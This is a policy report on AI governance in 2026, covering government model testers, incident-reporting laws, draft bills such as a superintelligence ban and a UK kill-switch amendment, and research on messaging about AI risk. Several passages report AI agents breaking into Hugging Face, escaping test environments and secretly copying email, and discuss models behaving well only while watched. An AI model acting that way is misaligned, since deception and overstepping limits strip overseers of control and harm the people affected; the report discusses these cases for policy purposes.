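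Stretton's rule would keep Horizon's fellows away from AI altogether, which would defeat the purpose. A better rule would exclude donors who could profit from the laws in question and limit how much any other donor gives. TechCongress says it takes no corporate money, gets no more than 20% of its budget from any one funder and gives funders no say over selection, training or placement. A new programme should copy these rules and publish what each donor gave. Moore also argues, plausibly, that fellows who understand technology make Congress harder for special interests to sway. But only Congress can remove the conflict of interest entirely, by hiring such people itself.

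### Government bodies that test models

A technical adviser can question a company's claims but can't check them without access to its models. Two government bodies exist partly to check such claims: Britain's AI Security Institute, in the science and technology department, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department. Both were called "AI safety institutes" until 2025.

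A company typically gives government testers access to a model before releasing it. They check whether it can do dangerous things, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, and whether they can get past its safeguards. They then report their findings to the company, which decides whether to fix any problems, restrict the model or release it as it is. Private evaluators work in much the same way.

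This depends on the company's goodwill, because neither body has a general legal power to demand a model or to stop a release. Testers who publish something embarrassing may get less time with the next model, or a weaker version of it. A written agreement can reduce this risk if it settles five things in advance:

- how long before release the testers get the model;
- whether they also get a version without safeguards;
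- whether they can see models that the company uses only internally;
- what they may publish without the company's consent;
- which results would oblige the company to delay.

Getting companies to accept red lines in advance matters most, because they will find it harder to ignore limits they have already agreed to. Government access to internal models is also becoming more important, because companies now use their strongest systems in research well before releasing them.

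80,000 Hours thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing the weights of American models (the files that make up a trained system) and so has fuller access to them than the American government does. This is a campaigner's suspicion, and briefings should not present it as fact. But the American government's access does depend largely on what companies agree to share.

Testing bodies also compete for staff with the companies they test. Transformer reports that the British institute is exempt from the usual civil service pay limits. Similar bodies will probably need the same exemption. Even with it, a government can't match the shares that frontier companies give their staff, so it should expect people to leave and make sure it keeps their methods and records when they do.

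80,000 Hours recommends seeking funding for CAISI in a must-pass spending bill, because it expects American AI regulation to be based there. The request is modest and could appeal to both parties. More money would pay for better tests, but companies could still ignore the results.

### Assessments that opponents will accept

Test results cover one model at a time, so legislators also need a trusted summary of the overall evidence. California's Health Benefits Review Program, a university-affiliated body, provides a good example by summarising the evidence on every proposed health insurance mandate. Its funding doesn't depend on the legislature or the governor, its staff are not allowed to disclose their politics at work, and it makes no recommendations. An interviewee told Ashtari and colleagues that its findings sometimes disappoint lawmakers, who still accept them as a baseline and then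 argue about the policy itself.

The old Office of Technology Assessment earned trust differently, by having committee heads request its reports and a politically balanced board of a dozen legislators approve them. A team at the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, now does part of that work and has grown from 49 people in 2019 to more than 100. Kosar calls the team "better than nothing". Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-centre technology group, thinks a full replacement would cost closer to $100 million a year. That is tiny by federal standards, but few members want to argue for it because voters tend to think Congress already has too many staff.

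The International AI Safety Report does similar work for many governments at once. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. About 30 countries, along with the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD, nominated members of a panel that advises the writers. Like the Californian summaries, the report sets out evidence and leaves the choice of policy to governments.

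An adviser can use the report to show a sceptical official that a concern isn't just one campaign group's opinion. But governments that nominated panellists have not promised to act on its findings. The report also dates quickly, and the February edition predates the July breach of Hugging Face. National bodies can sometimes respond faster to a particular event. Germany's parliament, which kept its own technology assessment office, had a study of generative AI within six months of ChatGPT's release.

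### Answers that companies have to give

AI companies know some facts that no one else does, and a congressional committee can demand them under oath. 80,000 Hours suggests asking OpenAI, Anthropic and Google which models they are training now, how much computing power they are using, and whether they have left any embarrassing safety test results unpublished. It also suggests asking OpenAI for every experiment behind its claim that the looped transformer, a new model design, does little to make a system's reasoning harder to monitor. These are good questions because each calls for a record or a number, while a witness can answer a question like "Is your model safe?" without giving any specifics.

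Even a pointed hearing may produce little. AP reports that in two hearings in early December, one private and one public, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, did little to ease lawmakers' concerns about advanced chips reaching China. A committee will do better if it gets the documents beforehand and has someone with technical knowledge, such as a fellow, read them. It should also let the minority party choose some witnesses. In California, a Republican interviewee complained that Democrats cancelled informational hearings when Republicans proposed speakers with a different view.

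Hearings depend on someone knowing what to ask, whereas a duty to report incidents would make companies tell the government what happened without being asked. AP lists mandatory reporting among the leading proposals in Congress. House Democrats have asked companies to report incidents within 48 hours, but that deadline would hardly have helped in July, because most of the delay came before OpenAI noticed its agents' attack. A reporting law therefore needs to require companies to monitor their agents and keep logs, as well as set a deadline.

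It also needs a list of reportable events that leaves companies little discretion. California's lawsuit accuses OpenAI of disclosing only some of its losses of control. Whether or not a court agrees, a company that decides for itself what is serious enough to disclose will be tempted to count few events as serious. Reports should go to an agency whose staff can understand them, and the law should set a deadline for the agency to say what it will do about each serious report.

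The European Union has gone further than Britain or the United States. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, require access to a model to evaluate it, and order a company to restrict or withdraw one. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce these powers with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer can be fined for that alone. The Commission still needs staff who can tell a complete answer from an evasive one, and it has to recruit them from the same small pool of experts as other employers.

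## Drafting laws before the moment to pass them

The European Commission has its powers over AI companies because European legislators finished the AI Act in 2024, two years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Congress had passed nothing comparable when the attack came, and members who wanted to respond had to look for a bill to support.

### How two shocks changed Congress in 2026

A policy window is a short period, often after a shocking event, in which officials will pass measures they would otherwise refuse. The political scientist John Kingdon developed the idea in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He described three streams that mostly run separately: the problems that worry officials, the proposals that specialists work on, and politics, such as elections and the public mood. A window opens when the three meet. It rarely stays open long enough for anyone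 to develop a new proposal, so the people who succeed usually have one ready and have been waiting for a problem to attach it to. Some windows are predictable, such as the start of a new Congress, while others follow disasters.

The events of 2026 partly fit this account. On 3 September, six weeks after OpenAI admitted its part in the July attack, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports that Sanders's office gave the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as the reason. The office also cited the companies' promises to stop if their technology outpaced their safeguards.

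Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic five days later. Within three days, dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promoted a bill he had already written with a Republican, Nathaniel Moran, which would make developers build a "kill switch" into their systems. That month, ten House members from both parties also asked their leaders to fast-track pending AI bills because agents had escaped from test environments, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

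Coxon's resignation seems to have made many more members speak up, and several of them turned to proposals that already existed, as Kingdon would have expected. The resignation can't have prompted the ban, because the sponsors had announced it before he spoke.

But congressional leaders didn't act. The House had four working days left before a six-week recess, and the Speaker used them for a narrow bill on data centres. One senior Democrat told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. By early December the shocks had changed what members said and which bills they introduced, but had not yet affected what Congress passed. AP found several bills and drafts in circulation at that point, but no consensus on what a final law should contain.

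80,000 Hours believes that the attack and the resignation built more support in Congress than anything else. That is plausible, but the approaching election may also have contributed. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) notes that possible 2028 presidential candidates were also rushing to release AI plans.

### The argument for preparing now

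80,000 Hours wants many people to draft excellent legislation while there is still time to think. Its argument has three premises:

1. Another shock will come, at least as striking as those of 2026.
2. Officials will then be willing to do far more than they are today.
3. Laws written in the weeks after a shock will be poor unless somebody has prepared them.

More incidents like July's are very likely, since three companies reported such failures within a few months. A bigger shock is less certain. 80,000 Hours gives examples ranging from an attack that interrupts services ordinary people use to a pandemic caused by AI. After a shock as severe as a pandemic, it might be too late for any law to help. And if AI causes harm gradually, as people who see it as a normal technology expect, there may never be a single event that creates an opportunity to pass laws.

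The claim about willingness is weaker because it is a supposition. 80,000 Hours suggests that willingness could become 10 or 100 times greater, but nobody has measured it. Past shocks have had very different effects. President George W. Bush signed the Patriot Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In December 2012 a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School, and four months later a bill to extend background checks on gun buyers got 54 votes in the Senate, six short of the 60 it needed. Public anger didn't overcome an organised opposition with enough votes to block the bill, and AI companies and their allies could organise similar opposition to AI laws.

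The ban itself provides some evidence that haste makes for poor drafting. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary from early September, defined superintelligence as a system that can "match or exceed" people across "a broad range" of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. An ordinary chatbot that translates, writes code and passes exams arguably meets that definition. When they introduced the bill three weeks later, the definition covered only systems that exceed people across most domains, according to the release in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. They had time to narrow it because nobody was about to vote on the bill.

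Critics fear that drafting laws in advance will lead to overly broad rules being passed in a panic. The Patriot Act supports their concern, because the Justice Department had wanted some of its surveillance powers well before the September 11 attacks. Congress set 16 of the act's provisions to expire at the end of 2005, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. A ready draft can therefore help officials get powers they have long wanted, and an expiry date may not ensure that those powers end.

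80,000 Hours' own forecast strengthens this objection. The organization expects that after a severe shock, politicians will see interference with AI companies as desirable in itself, the typical legislator in the debate will know less about AI, and campaigners will rally behind the slogan "ban superintelligence". The most drastic draft available may then win. However, legislators will want to pass something whether or not anyone has prepared, so those who refuse to draft bills leave them to work from other people's drafts. A better precaution is to prepare a moderate bill as well as a drastic one, and to write down beforehand what kind of event would justify each.

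A funder might weigh this as follows, using invented numbers. Suppose there is a 30% chance of an opportunity to pass a law in the next two years, and a ready draft raises the chance of a good law in that case from 20% to 40%. The draft then adds six percentage points to the overall chance of a good law. If it also raises the chance of a harmful law from 10% to 20% in that case, it adds three points to the overall chance of a harmful law. The draft is then worth funding only if the harmful law would do less than twice as much damage as the good law would do good.

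### What a ready draft contains

A draft law needs a trigger for its powers, definitions of what it covers, someone with the authority to act, a way to enforce decisions, and a date for review. Two texts show how hard these are to get right: the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026, which The Standard describes in some detail, and NC12, an amendment that Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed to a British cybersecurity bill. *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (Sobel, 2026) contains the full wording of NC12.

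| | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Amendment NC12 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The law's passage, which starts a pause on advanced AI at once | A compromised network, an AI system that helped to cause it, and a catastrophic risk |
| Definitions | Advanced AI is a system trained with at least 10^25 operations. Superintelligence surpasses people in most fields or can destroy or disempower humanity | A catastrophic risk is a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to life |
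| Authority | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | The Secretary of State, who could order data centres or AI systems to shut down |
| Enforcement | Up to 20 years in prison for some reckless breaches, ten-year bans from the industry, and forced closure of companies | A criminal offence for failing to meet the requirements on data centres, and powers to close premises |
| Review | The department adjusts the computing threshold every year, but the ban is permanent | A report to Parliament within seven days of an order and reports on threats every six months, but no expiry date |

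A cluster of 10,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach the threshold of 10^25 operations in about 29 days. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, slightly above that threshold. The pause would therefore cover far more than the newest models, though Casar stresses that it would not cover all AI.

During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system. Read literally, this would stop a company from retraining a released model to remove a dangerous flaw. A draft prepared in advance should exempt safety repairs and specify who approves them.

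The pause also has no fixed end. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) explains that it would last until the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A president who disliked both the department and the pause could leave the department's posts empty, but that would prolong the pause. Filling them with people who would write weak rules would end it. The three serious bills that Congress had by December avoid some of this trouble by putting the regulator inside the Commerce Department, which already exists.

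After the pause, companies would need a charter from the department. They would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to deceive people. This ban may be the hardest part to apply, since even today's chatbots can write a convincing lie. The draft needs a test that separates such lies from deception that would help a system escape control.

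NC12 is narrower and has better safeguards. Data centre operators would have to install the equipment needed for a shutdown and hold regular exercises. If the government closed a site, the operator could ask the High Court to cancel the order or award compensation. But the amendment would only allow ministers to create these powers later, through regulations, and without those regulations the government would have no power to order a shutdown in an emergency.

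Its definitions also leave a gap. They cover AI systems available to many people in Britain or to providers of essential services, so they seem to exclude a model that escaped during internal testing, before release. That kind of failure alarmed Congress. Drafters can catch such gaps by applying their text to past incidents and asking what an official could have done under it on each day of the incident.

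NC12's phrase about "superintelligent AI" appears only in a list of threats that the six-monthly reports must cover, and no power depends on it. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* therefore overstates the case when it suggests that NC12 could be the first law to define superintelligence.

Drafters can reuse some definitions from existing law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), the long discussion draft from June, takes most of its definition of AI from a defence law Congress passed in 2018. Reusing a definition avoids arguments over new wording, but this one is so broad that the draft needs others to single out frontier models.

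### Where the two texts stand

Neither text has become law. The ban is in committee in both chambers and will lapse in January, but Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of its original supporters, wants Democrats to make it a priority on their first day in control. The Los Angeles Times described its chances in the Republican Congress as slim, though several employees of AI companies endorsed it. The bill would have a better chance under Democratic leadership, but it would still need Republican votes and a way to overcome the president's opposition.

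MPs debated the British cybersecurity bill on 16 June. Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) shows NC12 grouped with many other amendments, on subjects from supermarkets to election security. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* records that the House rejected one of them, on digital sovereignty, by 255 votes to 77. NC12 probably was not added to the bill either. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) shows that by late August the bill had reached the House of Lords, where peers were tabling further amendments. Supporters therefore had another chance to propose the clause.

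### Ways past a presidential veto

The Democrats lack the votes to override President Trump's veto, but 80,000 Hours describes four ways to make progress anyway.

Congress can start with measures that almost everyone supports. 80,000 Hours thinks some could win 70 to 90 votes in the Senate, enough to override a veto if two-thirds of the House also agreed. It suggests making companies protect their models from theft before they train stronger ones, tightening export controls on China and pursuing chip smugglers. It is less sure about kill switches, and no vote has tested any of these estimates.

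Members can also attach a provision to a bill that must pass, such as the annual defence bill. Congress has overcome Trump's opposition this way before, overriding his December 2020 veto of the defence bill within ten days. Committees usually write the bill in late spring or early summer, so anyone who wants a clause in the next one should have the wording and a sponsor by March. A short clause is more likely to get through than a proposal for a new department.

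Opponents of regulation can use the same route. In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year freeze on state AI laws into a large budget bill, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. A drafting team should therefore also prepare short amendments that would remove provisions it opposes.

Democrats can use their new Senate majority to reject a nominee whose views on AI they consider dangerous, or to delay one until the administration makes a concession. A president can often work around a rejection by appointing someone temporarily. Neither the confirmation process nor hearings can create a legal duty for a company, but what witnesses admit under oath at hearings can show drafters what a law needs to cover.

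80,000 Hours doesn't expect these four routes to be enough. It wants California to act in the meantime.

### How a failed Californian bill prepared a later one

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener. It covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10^26 operations. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

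Newsom also asked a group of experts to advise on rules for frontier AI. Their final report, in June 2025, favoured transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistle-blowers. Wiener rewrote another bill, SB 53, to follow much of this advice, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that sets out which dangerous capabilities they test for and how they will respond. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law protects staff who report serious dangers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. It omits the earlier bill's duty of care, shutdown requirement and compulsory audits.

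Wiener learned from the failed bill which provisions the governor would not accept. The bill also led to a report that gave authority to the next bill, SB 53, and left supporters with tested wording. SB 53 had been in force for six months when the agents attacked Hugging Face, and no disaster had prompted its passage. It passed because Wiener gave up the parts that companies disliked most, so the case is better evidence for persistence and compromise than for waiting for a shock.

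New York followed a similar course. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act, which Alex Bores sponsored in the Assembly, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The amendments removed a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

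Congress could still override both laws. AP reports that members have not agreed on whether federal rules should replace state rules. Supporters of the state laws should insist that any federal bill set a minimum standard that states may exceed, or at least keep the duties companies already have.

### Competitiveness and the danger of fixing rules too early

Trump presents AI as a race. In September he said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the US was well ahead of China. The Standard reports that his Executive Order 14409 rules out compulsory licences for new models, though it includes measures on national security. The argument is that a rival would use any time the US lost, and then set the terms on which everyone else lives with the technology.

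This is a serious objection to a pause in one country. Casar acknowledges that some people in the technology industry oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. His bill would direct the government to seek such an agreement, but the pause would begin at once and a treaty could take years. Drafters could address this with a short initial pause, extended only if China accepts comparable limits that inspectors can verify. That would set American developers back less if talks failed, though supporters of a full ban would say that it lets China decide whether the pause continues.

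Competitiveness is a much weaker argument against protecting models from theft, which would help the US keep its lead, or against reporting incidents, which takes a company little time. Even some people who fear superintelligence want smaller steps than the ban. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary".

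The fear of fixing rules too early comes more from limited knowledge than from concern about China. Moran, the Republican behind the kill-switch bill, wants AI to flourish and calls for prudent policymaking. The British government made a similar case for keeping its cybersecurity bill narrow, telling Parliament in July that "we regulate only where we must", according to Westminster Brief. A fixed computing threshold can become outdated. It will miss dangerous models if developers learn to get the same abilities from less training, and it will catch harmless ones if computing gets cheaper.

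But this objection applies mostly to passing a law early, not to drafting one. A team can revise a draft in an afternoon, while changing a statute may take years. Campaigners may grow attached to their wording and stop revising it, so someone should check the definitions against new systems every few months.

Congress could also legislate in stages. Senator Josh Hawley's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, would set up a testing programme in the Energy Department. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* (2025) lists a fine of at least $1 million a day for violations. According to the text on Congress.wiki, the energy secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, based on the programme's results, within 360 days. The bill never left committee. If Congress had passed it that autumn, the plan would have been due a few months after the Hugging Face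 attack, when members were asking what to do.

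## Informing the public: what to say, through whom, and at what cost

A bill can die in committee, as Hawley's did, when no member expects to lose votes over it. Many campaigners therefore try to reach voters. Most Americans already think AI is developing too fast, so the organizers of a new campaign have to decide what they want from the public other than concern.

### Four aims and the messages that suit them

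| Aim | What the audience should end up doing | Message that suits it | A fair measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Explaining why a system that passes its tests might still be dangerous | A detailed explanation with a worked example | Questions nobody can answer just by agreeing |
| Concern | Ranking AI higher among the country's problems | A recent, concrete event | Unprompted answers about the most important problems |
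| Support for a measure | Backing one provision, knowing its cost | What the provision requires and of whom | Support after hearing the opponents' best argument |
| Recruitment | Giving time, money or a career | What a newcomer can do this month | People still active after six months |

Someone who has just heard that AI could kill everyone doesn't yet know whether to support incident reporting or a ban. People can also support incident reporting without believing that AI could cause extinction.

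In Cold Takes, Karnofsky says he wants people to understand the issue well enough to defend a reasonable position in a detailed argument, which is much harder to achieve than getting them to agree that "AI safety is important". He thinks it can do harm to tell people only that AI will soon be enormously powerful, or only that it is dangerous, without explaining how. Either message can persuade people to build it before a rival does. A vague warning also leaves people easy to reassure. If they expect AI to do harm through crude mistakes, they may decide that the danger has passed once those mistakes become rare.

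These are the messages he would like more people to spread:

- AI could come into conflict with all of humanity, including the people who built it, so building it first is no protection.
- An AI system may behave well only while people can catch it misbehaving, so reassuring test results can mislead. Karnofsky compares this to Lance Armstrong, who looked unusually clean while cycling was cracking down on drugs.
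- Developers should have to demonstrate that a powerful system is safe before they release it.
- Research on alignment is good for society and interesting in itself.
- Companies and governments may need to act in unusual ways, for example by putting safety above returns to shareholders.
- The world isn't ready for what may be coming.

Karnofsky bases the list on reasoning and on cases he says he has seen but doesn't describe. The message about deception has become easier to explain since he wrote the list. He acknowledged then that AI systems didn't really deceive people in this way, but a campaigner today can point to the OpenAI agent that wrote scripts to secretly copy email.

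He also prefers that speakers talk repeatedly with people who already trust them rather than rely on one viral post, although they reach far fewer people this way.

### Whether the public should hear about extinction first

Some campaigners think the public should hear about nearer harms first. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, give three psychological reasons. People push away reminders of their own death. They underestimate exponential growth, so the idea of AI rapidly improving itself feels unrealistic. They also engage more with problems that affect their own lives, and nobody has experienced an AI takeover.

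Search data also support this. Few people searched for "AI extinction" even after the 2023 statement on extinction, and searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported suicides linked to chatbots. Two of the paper's four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that tries to mobilise the public on AI, so they have some stake in the strategy they recommend.

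*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology founder, takes the argument further by claiming that narrow harms can lead to broad laws. After the British teenager Molly Russell died, her father's campaign about what Instagram had shown her helped bring about the Online Safety Act, which the government has since extended to AI chatbots. The founder hopes that concern about child safety or jobs could similarly lead to rules for frontier AI, but concedes that this is the least proven part of the case.

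This does look like the strategy's weak point. A law that keeps children off companion chatbots does nothing to contain an agent during a test, and a town that rejects a data centre may only send it to another town. The strategy makes more sense when one measure covers both kinds of harm, as a duty to report incidents could if the law listed both suicides linked to chatbots and escapes from test environments.

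Two arguments that García Martínez makes about briefings can also be made for telling the public plainly about the worst outcomes. Doing so is more honest, and talking about nearer harms instead attracts people who want different laws. For example, someone who joins to protect jobs may be satisfied with a retraining scheme.

Jacob Coxon's warning in September was very stark, and it spread widely. According to Fortune (2026), it was at least the fifth notable resignation or mass statement over safety at the leading companies since 2023, and it drew a bigger response than the others. One difference was support from inside Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team there, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10% and said the company has no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems.

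The Hugging Face breach had probably also made loss of control seem less abstract. If so, tests from 2025 may understate how well warnings about it work now. But people who pay attention don't necessarily act, and nobody has measured what those who read about Coxon did next.

As with briefings, how a campaign should open depends on what it is asking for. A campaign for incident reporting will probably keep more of its audience if it begins with the July breach. One reader of the essay replied that the case for extinction risk is wrong and that they would never join a movement devoted solely to it, but would join one about harms they can already see.

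### The reported halving of concern

The same essay cites a Seismic survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries for its claim that public concern about loss of control fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Campaigners should check this claim before repeating it.

That survey can't show a fall by itself. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, Seismic questioned about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, all in June 2025. The 67% presumably comes from an earlier poll, which may have covered different countries and asked a different question. The essay doesn't give the wording of either question. Trippenbach and colleagues cite the same Seismic survey, along with other polls, for the claim that concern is holding steady at around 60%. The press release for the survey, Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), describes concern about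 AI as close to breaking into the mainstream.

Differences in wording and sample can easily produce a 31-point gap. A poll that counts everyone who is "somewhat" or "very" concerned will report a much higher number than one that counts only the strongest answer. GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* (2026), for example, counts only the strongest answer when it reports that 40% of Generation Z Americans call the dangers of AI "very serious". In China only about 13% do, so adding or dropping one country can also change an average a lot.

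Repeating the same question gives a more reliable trend. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* compares answers from British adults in October 2023 and June 2026. The share who see more risks than benefits in AI rose from 48% to 52%, and the share who see more benefits fell from 38% to 34%. The 2026 survey had 2,055 respondents. If the earlier one was about as large, a change of four points is slightly more than chance would usually produce. The question concerns AI in general, but GZERO Media (2026) reports that in a poll in several countries by the research firm Public First, many respondents named scenarios in which AI "takes control" as a major source of anxiety.

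### What message tests have found

Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, three on each of six themes. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk came last.

This method ranks messages well, but it doesn't measure whether any of them works, because the study had no control group that read something unrelated. Even the lowest-ranked message might persuade people. People might also have ranked a message first only because they think it ought to persuade them.

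Social Change Lab, a British group that studies social movements, ran a randomised trial in March 2026. It assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI, eleven in all, and measured how willing they were to act. On the trial's index, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. Anger predicted willingness to act, but anxiety did not.

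The index scores each harm relative to the strongest, which is set at 100, so a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of readers acted. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, but that total doesn't show which text persuaded them. The trial's result on jobs also differs from Trippenbach's. The two trials used different countries and methods, and they offered different choices, since none of Trippenbach's six themes was the environment.

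Reading about AI-enabled warfare raised concern about extinction more than reading about extinction did, which is a more encouraging result for people who want to talk about the worst outcomes. This may be because reading about war shows people how AI might kill them, which is the detail Karnofsky wants messages to include.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested whether talk of extinction distracts the public from present harms, as Raji feared it would distract lawmakers. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States, using news headlines about catastrophe, present harms or benefits. The catastrophe headlines raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about present harms. Respondents remained far more worried about present harms, according to the university's own account in SciTechDaily's *Today’s AI Risks Are Scarier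 Than Doomsday Predictions, Study Finds* (2025).

This is good evidence that worrying about one risk doesn't make readers worry less about another. It doesn't settle the question for Congress or newspapers, because hearings and front pages are limited, and time or space given to extinction leaves less for other issues.

*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports an experiment with 1,794 people in which stories about one identifiable victim raised concern the most. The most compelling story was about a victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, although it was the only one set in an imagined future. In an online experiment on AI's energy use, Brodeur found that a message about environmental damage raised support for regulation, and that it made little difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered it. Campaigners may therefore worry too much about finding a famous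 spokesperson, at least for subjects people already understand.

Results from volunteers deserve less weight. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public Harvard talk on existential risk raised its median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development from 50% to 70%. People who had known less about the subject changed their estimates more. But an audience that starts at 50% is hardly typical, there was no comparison group, and people answered again right after the talk. Wilson's pilot provides even weaker evidence, since people read for about three minutes and then said how much their own views had changed.

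### Running a test, and why the effect fades

A campaign that wants to test its own messages can do it in six steps:

1. Choose one outcome that fits the aim, preferably an action such as signing a petition.
2. Write versions of similar length that differ in only one respect.
3. Add a version about something unrelated, for comparison.
4. Publish the plan for analysing the results, then assign people to versions at random.
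5. Measure the outcome straight afterwards, and again some weeks later.
6. Test the winner again on new people, because the best of many messages is partly lucky.

Social Change Lab's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding proposal for tests in Britain and the United States, asks for $52,750. Most of that, $36,825, pays for six months of a researcher's time, while recruiting participants costs $13,175.

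Testing messages on too few people is still a common mistake. Suppose a quarter of the comparison group signs a petition and a message would raise that to 30%. A campaign would need about 1,250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 3,467 people split into twelve equal groups, it could reliably detect only differences of at least 10 or 11 percentage points. In a ranking of messages from such a test, the difference between the top and bottom is therefore more trustworthy than the order of neighboring messages.

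Testing messages in the field is a more reliable way to learn what persuades people than asking them. Extinction Rebellion worked with academics on a field experiment with Facebook advertisements for local climate events, which reached more than 350,000 users in three British cities. LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026) describes how the experiment compared urgent instructions with polite invitations, and different images. People responded to different advertisements from the ones they had said would move them.

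A message's effect fades because people forget what they read and other news replaces it. Part of the effect measured at first also comes from the subject being fresh in people's minds. If a message raises support by six points and the effect halves every two weeks, less than half a point remains after eight weeks. Alan Gerber and colleagues found that television advertisements in the 2006 race for governor of Texas changed voters' preferences substantially, but that most of the change soon disappeared.

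Longer conversations can have more lasting effects. In 2016 David Broockman and Joshua Kalla reported that doorstep conversations of about ten minutes reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. A campaign trying to win a vote should therefore spend the earlier months on conversations and save its advertisements for the final days.

### What people support, what they rank first and what decides their vote

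Large majorities in Britain and the United States support regulating AI. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites a poll in which 89% of Britons want an independent regulator with real powers, and an October 2025 Gallup poll in which 80% of Americans want rules on safety and data security even if they slow AI development. The Gallup question is better than most because it mentions a trade-off. In the first wave of Americans On AI, a tracker for which NORC collects the answers, 77% said AI is already behaving in ways its developers didn't intend or is likely to.

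Agreeing with a pollster takes no effort, though, and people show much less concern about AI when they have to choose among problems. In Seismic's survey, unprompted respondents ranked it below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Chatbot lawsuits, July's breach and an American election have followed, so AI may rank higher today. But 80,000 Hours still ranks it only fourth or fifth among the causes of the backlash at that election.

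The evidence about votes is the weakest. Diffusion.Au's *UK Compass* surveyed 2,774 British adults and claims that views on AI are "increasingly shaping how people vote". One survey can't show an increase, and people are poor judges of why they vote as they do. In the full report, *UK AI Compass*, the organisation's director calls the results a snapshot, which is the safer description.

People also worry more about AI's effects on others than on themselves. *What's scaring people about AI?*, by Travis M., reports that 55% of participants in an American study were highly concerned about its effects on society, while 2.4% were more worried about themselves than about society. King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds* describes a similar gap over jobs. AI could still become an election issue, because many voters judge governments more by the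 national economy than by their own finances. But worried people may also respond privately, in ways that put no pressure on legislators. In the June survey from King's, more than 40% said they were limiting their use of AI.

A campaign can better estimate how much AI affects people's votes by asking them to choose between hypothetical candidates who differ on AI, taxes and health care. If a candidate's position on AI changes few choices, politicians will have little reason to worry about the 89%.

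### What a minute of video costs

Online video reaches people who would never read a policy paper. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes an event in Berkeley, hosted by the Frame Fellowship, where creators who usually cover romance novels, climate change or tech tips learned to talk about the danger of rogue AI. Such creators already have their audience's trust, which fits Karnofsky's advice about repeated contact. They should disclose any payment, since viewers who discover it later may stop trusting both the creator and the cause.

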